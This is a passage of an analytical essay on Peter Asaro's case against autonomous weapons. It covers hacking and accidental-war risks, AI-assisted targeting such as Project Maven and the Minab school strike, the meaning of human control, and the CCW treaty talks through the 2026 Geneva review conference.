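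The same lack of soldiers could allow a small group to commit mass killing. Asaro thinks the essential feature of a weapon of mass destruction is that a few people can use it to kill a great many. An army of robots would have that feature, because nobody would need to persuade thousands of people to take part. MacIntosh's and Riesen's cases are not a reply to this, since they concern users with just aims.

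An enemy might also deceive a weapon without taking control of it. In the chapter, Asaro discusses attacks on a weapon's sensors, or on what they capture, and notes that GPS receivers work out their position from satellite signals (p. 221). False signals can therefore mislead a weapon about where it is. He told Carnegie Council that an enemy might even draw an attack onto a school or hospital to discredit the attacker. MacIntosh's point about radio links is a partial reply, because an enemy cannot take over a weapon through a link the weapon does not have. But cutting the link does not protect the sensors, and it prevents anyone who notices a mistake from stopping the attack.

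Hacking would make it harder to know who was responsible for an attack. A state whose robots had attacked somebody could claim that hackers had taken them over, and the claim might be true. Asaro says investigators could often find out, but a government under attack might have to respond before they finished. He fears that assassination would become more common if many countries could do it without anyone being sure who was behind it.

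Arms races would add to the uncertainty. A state that sees a rival developing autonomous weapons may build its own for fear of falling behind, though neither knows how well the weapons will work. Asaro worries particularly about autonomous vehicles that could follow nuclear-armed submarines for years and destroy them on command. A country whose submarines might not survive a first strike would lose its guaranteed means of retaliation, making a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

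War could also start by accident. Asaro imagines two countries' automated border systems encountering each other and beginning to fight without human approval. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms caused a sudden fall in the stock market. He also gives the defenders' reply that armies are unlikely to deploy weapons they cannot predict, because such weapons would be worse at their missions. That is a good reason to expect armies to test each weapon carefully, but it is less reassuring about encounters between rival states' weapons, since neither army can test its weapon against the other's secret software.

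Some critics add that wars with fewer dead soldiers would be easier to start. Riesen answers that this applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. Wood (2022) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* that states could use these weapons as an alternative to war, which might make war less likely.

### Project Maven and the recent wars

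Most of the evidence from the wars of 2025 and 2026 concerns systems that recommend targets to people. The best known is the US military's Project Maven, which began by using AI to identify objects in drone video. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, reports in its review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) that the project has since become part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses Anthropic's Claude to identify targets quickly. The review also mentions an American drone that, once activated, can pick out a moving target at sea and fire at it. Unlike Maven, this drone is an autonomous weapon, but the review describes only its capability, which is no evidence of how it would perform in combat.

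Software that recommends targets can still have the effect Asaro described. Airwars cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that, before October 2023, Israel's air force would run out of valuable targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", then found new ones much faster, and operators reviewed them only briefly. The software made targets easier to find, after guided bombs had made them easier to hit.

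The evidence from Iran is less clear. American forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war, but they were working from a long-standing list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. AI may therefore have had little to do with the opening pace. The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) reported that American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets by 6 April. Airwars considers AI's exact role in the targeting unclear.

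On 28 February, the first day of that war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike. The article put the number of children killed at 123, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

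EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so AI's exact role remained unresolved. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

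If Petraeus is right, human approval failed to protect civilians at Minab, which weakens any claim that approval alone is enough. But an autonomous weapon did not kill them. Such a weapon might also have hit the school if it had relied on the same old record, or it might have recognised the children and called off the attack. Testing Arkin's claim would require comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers on similar missions, counting the attacks they called off as well as those they carried out. Testing Asaro's would require estimating how many targets the same army would have attacked without the new weapons.

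## Human control and the campaign for a treaty

After Minab, requiring a person to approve each attack seems insufficient, and Asaro asks for more. He would let armies use machines for what they do well, but software could only block a shot that a person had decided to fire. He told Carnegie Council that if engineers build a system that is better at telling civilians from combatants, armies should put it in all their weapons as a safety catch.

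This combination can protect civilians better than the machine alone, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the soldier. Suppose a soldier would wrongly fire at 10 of every 100 civilians he meets, and an autonomous weapon would fire at 5. If the weapon's software were instead a safety catch on the soldier's gun, he would shoot only the civilians whom he and the software both misidentified, which is 1 in 200 if their mistakes are unrelated. This is a good reply to Arkin's argument from soldiers' mistakes. But the safety catch would also block some shots at real attackers, and it does not help in MacIntosh's cases, where waiting for a person leads to more deaths.

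The calculation fails if the same bad light or outdated map causes both the soldier and the software to make a mistake. It also fails if the software recommends a target first, because the person checking the target starts from that recommendation.

### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to specify how much judgement the person has to exercise. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) says that nobody can justify using force without understanding the reasons for it and its possible consequences. In a second statement that day, on technology, he criticises systems that produce target lists faster than people can check whether the targets are lawful. So the person must know about the particular attack and have enough time to use that knowledge, as well as the power to stop the weapon.

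Human control should also leave someone accountable for a weapon's use. In August 2019, Asaro complained to the CCW's expert group that the chair's draft report did not mention human control. He recommended a working paper by two ICRAC members, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, on what makes control over weapons meaningful. He hoped a treaty would use the paper's concepts to require states to give every weapon the elements of control needed for accountable use.

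An officer who has twenty seconds to approve or reject each target that a computer recommends does not have meaningful control. The officer might see a location, a label and a confidence score, and can stop the attack by pressing a button, but does not know why the software picked the building. Judging proportionality requires some idea of who is inside and what destroying the building would achieve, and the officer has no time to find out either. At twenty seconds each, one person could approve 1,800 targets in a ten-hour shift.

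Sometimes, though, a few seconds are enough to decide on an attack. A sailor who approves firing at a missile over the open sea has very little to weigh. An officer who has studied a site for a week, and takes ten seconds to confirm that nobody has walked into it, did most of the judging beforehand. So a minimum time per decision would be a poor rule. Better tests would be whether officers can give reasons for an attack beyond the computer's recommendation, and how often they reject its recommendations. Operators who reject one target in a thousand are not checking software that is wrong about one in ten.

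A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons would leave the officer's computer alone.

### The rule Asaro proposes

Asaro's proposed treaty might also cover that computer. He told Carnegie Council that it would prohibit systems that select and engage targets without human supervision. States would comply by showing how people control each weapon, and negotiators would not need a technical definition of an autonomous machine.

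That avoids a dispute diplomats have had for years. A state could not escape the rule by defining "autonomous" to cover only machines that understand higher-level intent, as Britain once did. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the government that has the weapon and knows how it works.

But it shifts some of the disagreement to what counts as "control". A navy could say that the officer who switches on a Phalanx gun controls it, and an army could say the same about a drone it sends out for a week. The treaty would still need a standard for telling these apart, and somebody to apply it. Asaro criticizes weapons reviews under Article 36 because few countries carry them out, governments do them alone, and they do not reveal whether they have ever rejected a weapon. His rule would have the same weakness if a government had to demonstrate control only to its own lawyers, but if it had to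 satisfy other states, it might have to disclose how its weapons work.

Asaro wants the treaty to apply outside war as well. He gives the example of tear gas, which police forces often use on crowds even though the chemical weapons ban prohibits it in international armed conflict. He fears a similar result for autonomous weapons unless the treaty expressly covers police and border forces. This follows from his argument, since a person shot at a border has at least as strong a claim to human judgement as a soldier. But covering these forces does not match the scope of the CCW, which deals with weapons in armed conflict. He has said that he is not trying to ban missile defences.

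Asaro does not expect the largest manufacturers to be the main obstacle to a treaty. By his account, the heads of BAE Systems and Dassault said at the World Economic Forum that they did not want to build autonomous weapons but would if states demanded them. He thinks such companies are used to working within prohibitions, such as the one on blinding lasers, and mostly want to know the rules.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need large industrial sites, and other countries can detect the radiation and seismic waves from their tests. An autonomous weapon may be small, and somebody could turn a remotely controlled drone into one by changing its code. An inspector who found a drone to be lawful would therefore know little about what it could do a day later.

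Asaro considers verification difficult but possible, and would let states decide how much of it they want. He suggests punishing the use of autonomous weapons, as states have done with chemical munitions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chemical attack leaves traces, whereas a missile makes the same crater whether a person or a program chose the target. Investigators would need records of who approved the strike and what that person knew. Asaro's rule could help if it required states to keep such records, although a government that had broken the treaty would have a strong motive to forge them.

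### From ICRAC's call to the General Assembly

A handful of scholars made ICRAC's 2009 appeal for arms control. In 2012 ICRAC became a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, which by early 2020 had campaigners from 130 organisations in more than 60 countries. Asaro told Carnegie Council that the campaign's work at the UN started with a report in the Human Rights Council and then moved to the CCW. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW states held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the discussion.

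By 2019 Asaro was impatient with that group. In a draft, the chair had proposed a "normative framework" without saying whether it would be binding. Asaro asked for a legally binding instrument and more discussion of ethics, particularly human dignity. He also objected to treating the group's "guiding principles" as an achievement, because states had adopted them only to guide their talks. A few months later, he told Carnegie Council that the group had just given itself two more years, and that about three weeks of meetings a year was too little time to agree on treaty language.

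The General Assembly was a second forum, where no single state can block a decision. According to the Red Cross, 164 states supported a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons introduced by Austria and 43 co-sponsors. A later resolution led to the May 2025 consultations in New York, where Asaro spoke for ICRAC on the 13th.

Asaro's two statements that day correspond to the chapter's two kinds of objection, a technical one about dangers and an ethical one about dignity. In the technical statement, he said that methods for verifying AI systems do not yet exist, that good data are scarce in a war zone, and that each substantial update to a system may require checking it again. He also warned that a sensor error could start or escalate a war. In the ethical statement, he added to the objection from dignity that training a program to learn the value of a life from data means abandoning human responsibility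 for it.

In the ethical statement, Asaro also conceded that machines could select some targets. He followed the Red Cross's two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Machines could select targets that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, as long as people could safely supervise the machines. They could not select people. They also could not select civilian objects, even ones that an enemy was using for military purposes, because attacking those requires a moral judgement about proportionality.

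This position is narrower than the duty he defended in 2012, which required a human decision before every use of lethal force. It also changes a distinction he drew in 2020, when he excused missile defences partly because they do not target vehicles with people inside. The new position adds the second criterion his definition lacked, and it makes the case of an officer who releases a weapon over a column of tanks much less of a problem for him.

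Allowing autonomous weapons to target tanks makes a treaty easier to negotiate, but it weakens the argument from dignity, because a tank's crew may die without any moral agent deciding on that attack. Asaro replies that force in war aims to remove a threat. Someone who targets a tank accepts that the people inside may die, whereas when a machine targets people, killing them is the goal. But a soldier's rifle is also a threat, and a designer could program a weapon to aim at rifles, which would kill the soldiers holding them. Asaro still needs to explain why the crew have a weaker claim to human judgement than the infantry walking beside them.

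### What the states want

The states that want a binding treaty mostly want something like the two-tier approach. In a 2023 communiqué that the Red Cross cites, thirty-two Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). It accepts in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) that existing law already restricts these weapons, but it thinks the law leaves gaps. In August 2026 its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for negotiations. According to the Red Cross text, they warned that without clear rules it would become harder to establish who was responsible for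 errors and violations. They also warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to the Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). This appeal includes both of Asaro's arguments, about responsibility and dignity.

Other states hold that existing law is sufficient. Their argument is reasonable, since a robot that shot at anything moving would already be illegal. Asaro agrees about such crude weapons but not about more discriminating ones, which could pass an Article 36 review limited to whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate. The main dispute is whether the law should regulate only the results of an attack or also require a person to decide on it. States that care only about results have little reason to want a new treaty.

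The United States has preferred non-binding principles. Its 2020 statement to the CCW, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, presents the technology's humanitarian benefits as a goal for states to pursue, not only as a possible excuse for the technology. Breaking Defense (2023) reported why the United States opposed a treaty. Washington feared that a ban would stop countries that obey treaties from using a developing technology in legitimate and even life-saving ways. It also argued that a treaty on weapons would ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms in other military systems, so it offered principles for all military uses of AI. Finally, it said that it was too early to negotiate because states still had basic disagreements.

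The point about other military systems is good, because many proposed bans would not cover the officer with twenty seconds. Asaro replied to Carnegie Council that a declaration without legal force would not be very effective, and that self-regulation had a poor record elsewhere in AI. A declaration can spread good practice among armies that already want it, but it gives other states no legal claim against an unwilling army.

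The argument that it was too early has weakened. In 2023 the CCW states gave their expert group three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations report (2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it at each session. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The peace organisation WILPF reports that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined.

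The draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Asaro welcomed that passage in May 2025 because it requires a person to assess the legal and ethical issues, including the effects of the machine's choice of targets. The wording is sensibly flexible, since a missile defence at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town, but it also allows governments to disagree about what a context requires. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow such control or meaningful human control.

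### The consensus rule and the 2026 conference

The CCW decides by consensus, which, as Asaro told Carnegie Council, gives every state a veto. If one of the 128 parties objects to a paragraph, the parties must delete it, rewrite it or give up the text. The state that wants the least therefore has the most influence over the wording. The CCW has still produced prohibitions, including one on blinding lasers, but its rules on landmines were so ineffective that states negotiated a separate treaty to ban the mines. The advantage of consensus is that any agreement has the approval of the countries that make the weapons.

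The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Wolf (2025) reported in *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* that the Secretary-General had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. In den Bosch had said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

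On the first day, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The conference had to cancel some of its formal meetings. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the call for binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in The News International (*'Killer robots'*, 2026).

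The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

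Switzerland and the Red Cross described the same decision differently. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting, in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Red Cross (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate. States have made a little progress, because they will now work on the instrument itself, while the expert group previously had to formulate only elements of one. But a government that prefers a political declaration can take part for two years without changing its position.

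Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. This division matches the two tiers Asaro accepted in 2025, but it does not obviously cover police forces or a ban based on dignity alone.

Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, The News International reports. Asaro raised this possibility in 2020, citing the landmine and cluster munition treaties as precedents. He was unsure what a treaty would achieve without the main developers, and pointed to the nuclear weapons ban, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. He hoped to persuade the major powers that a ban would protect them, because cheap swarms of small robots could let weaker countries threaten an aircraft carrier. Their actions so far do not suggest that they agree. States that have signed a ban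 may also leave it when they feel threatened. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russia, ThePrint notes.
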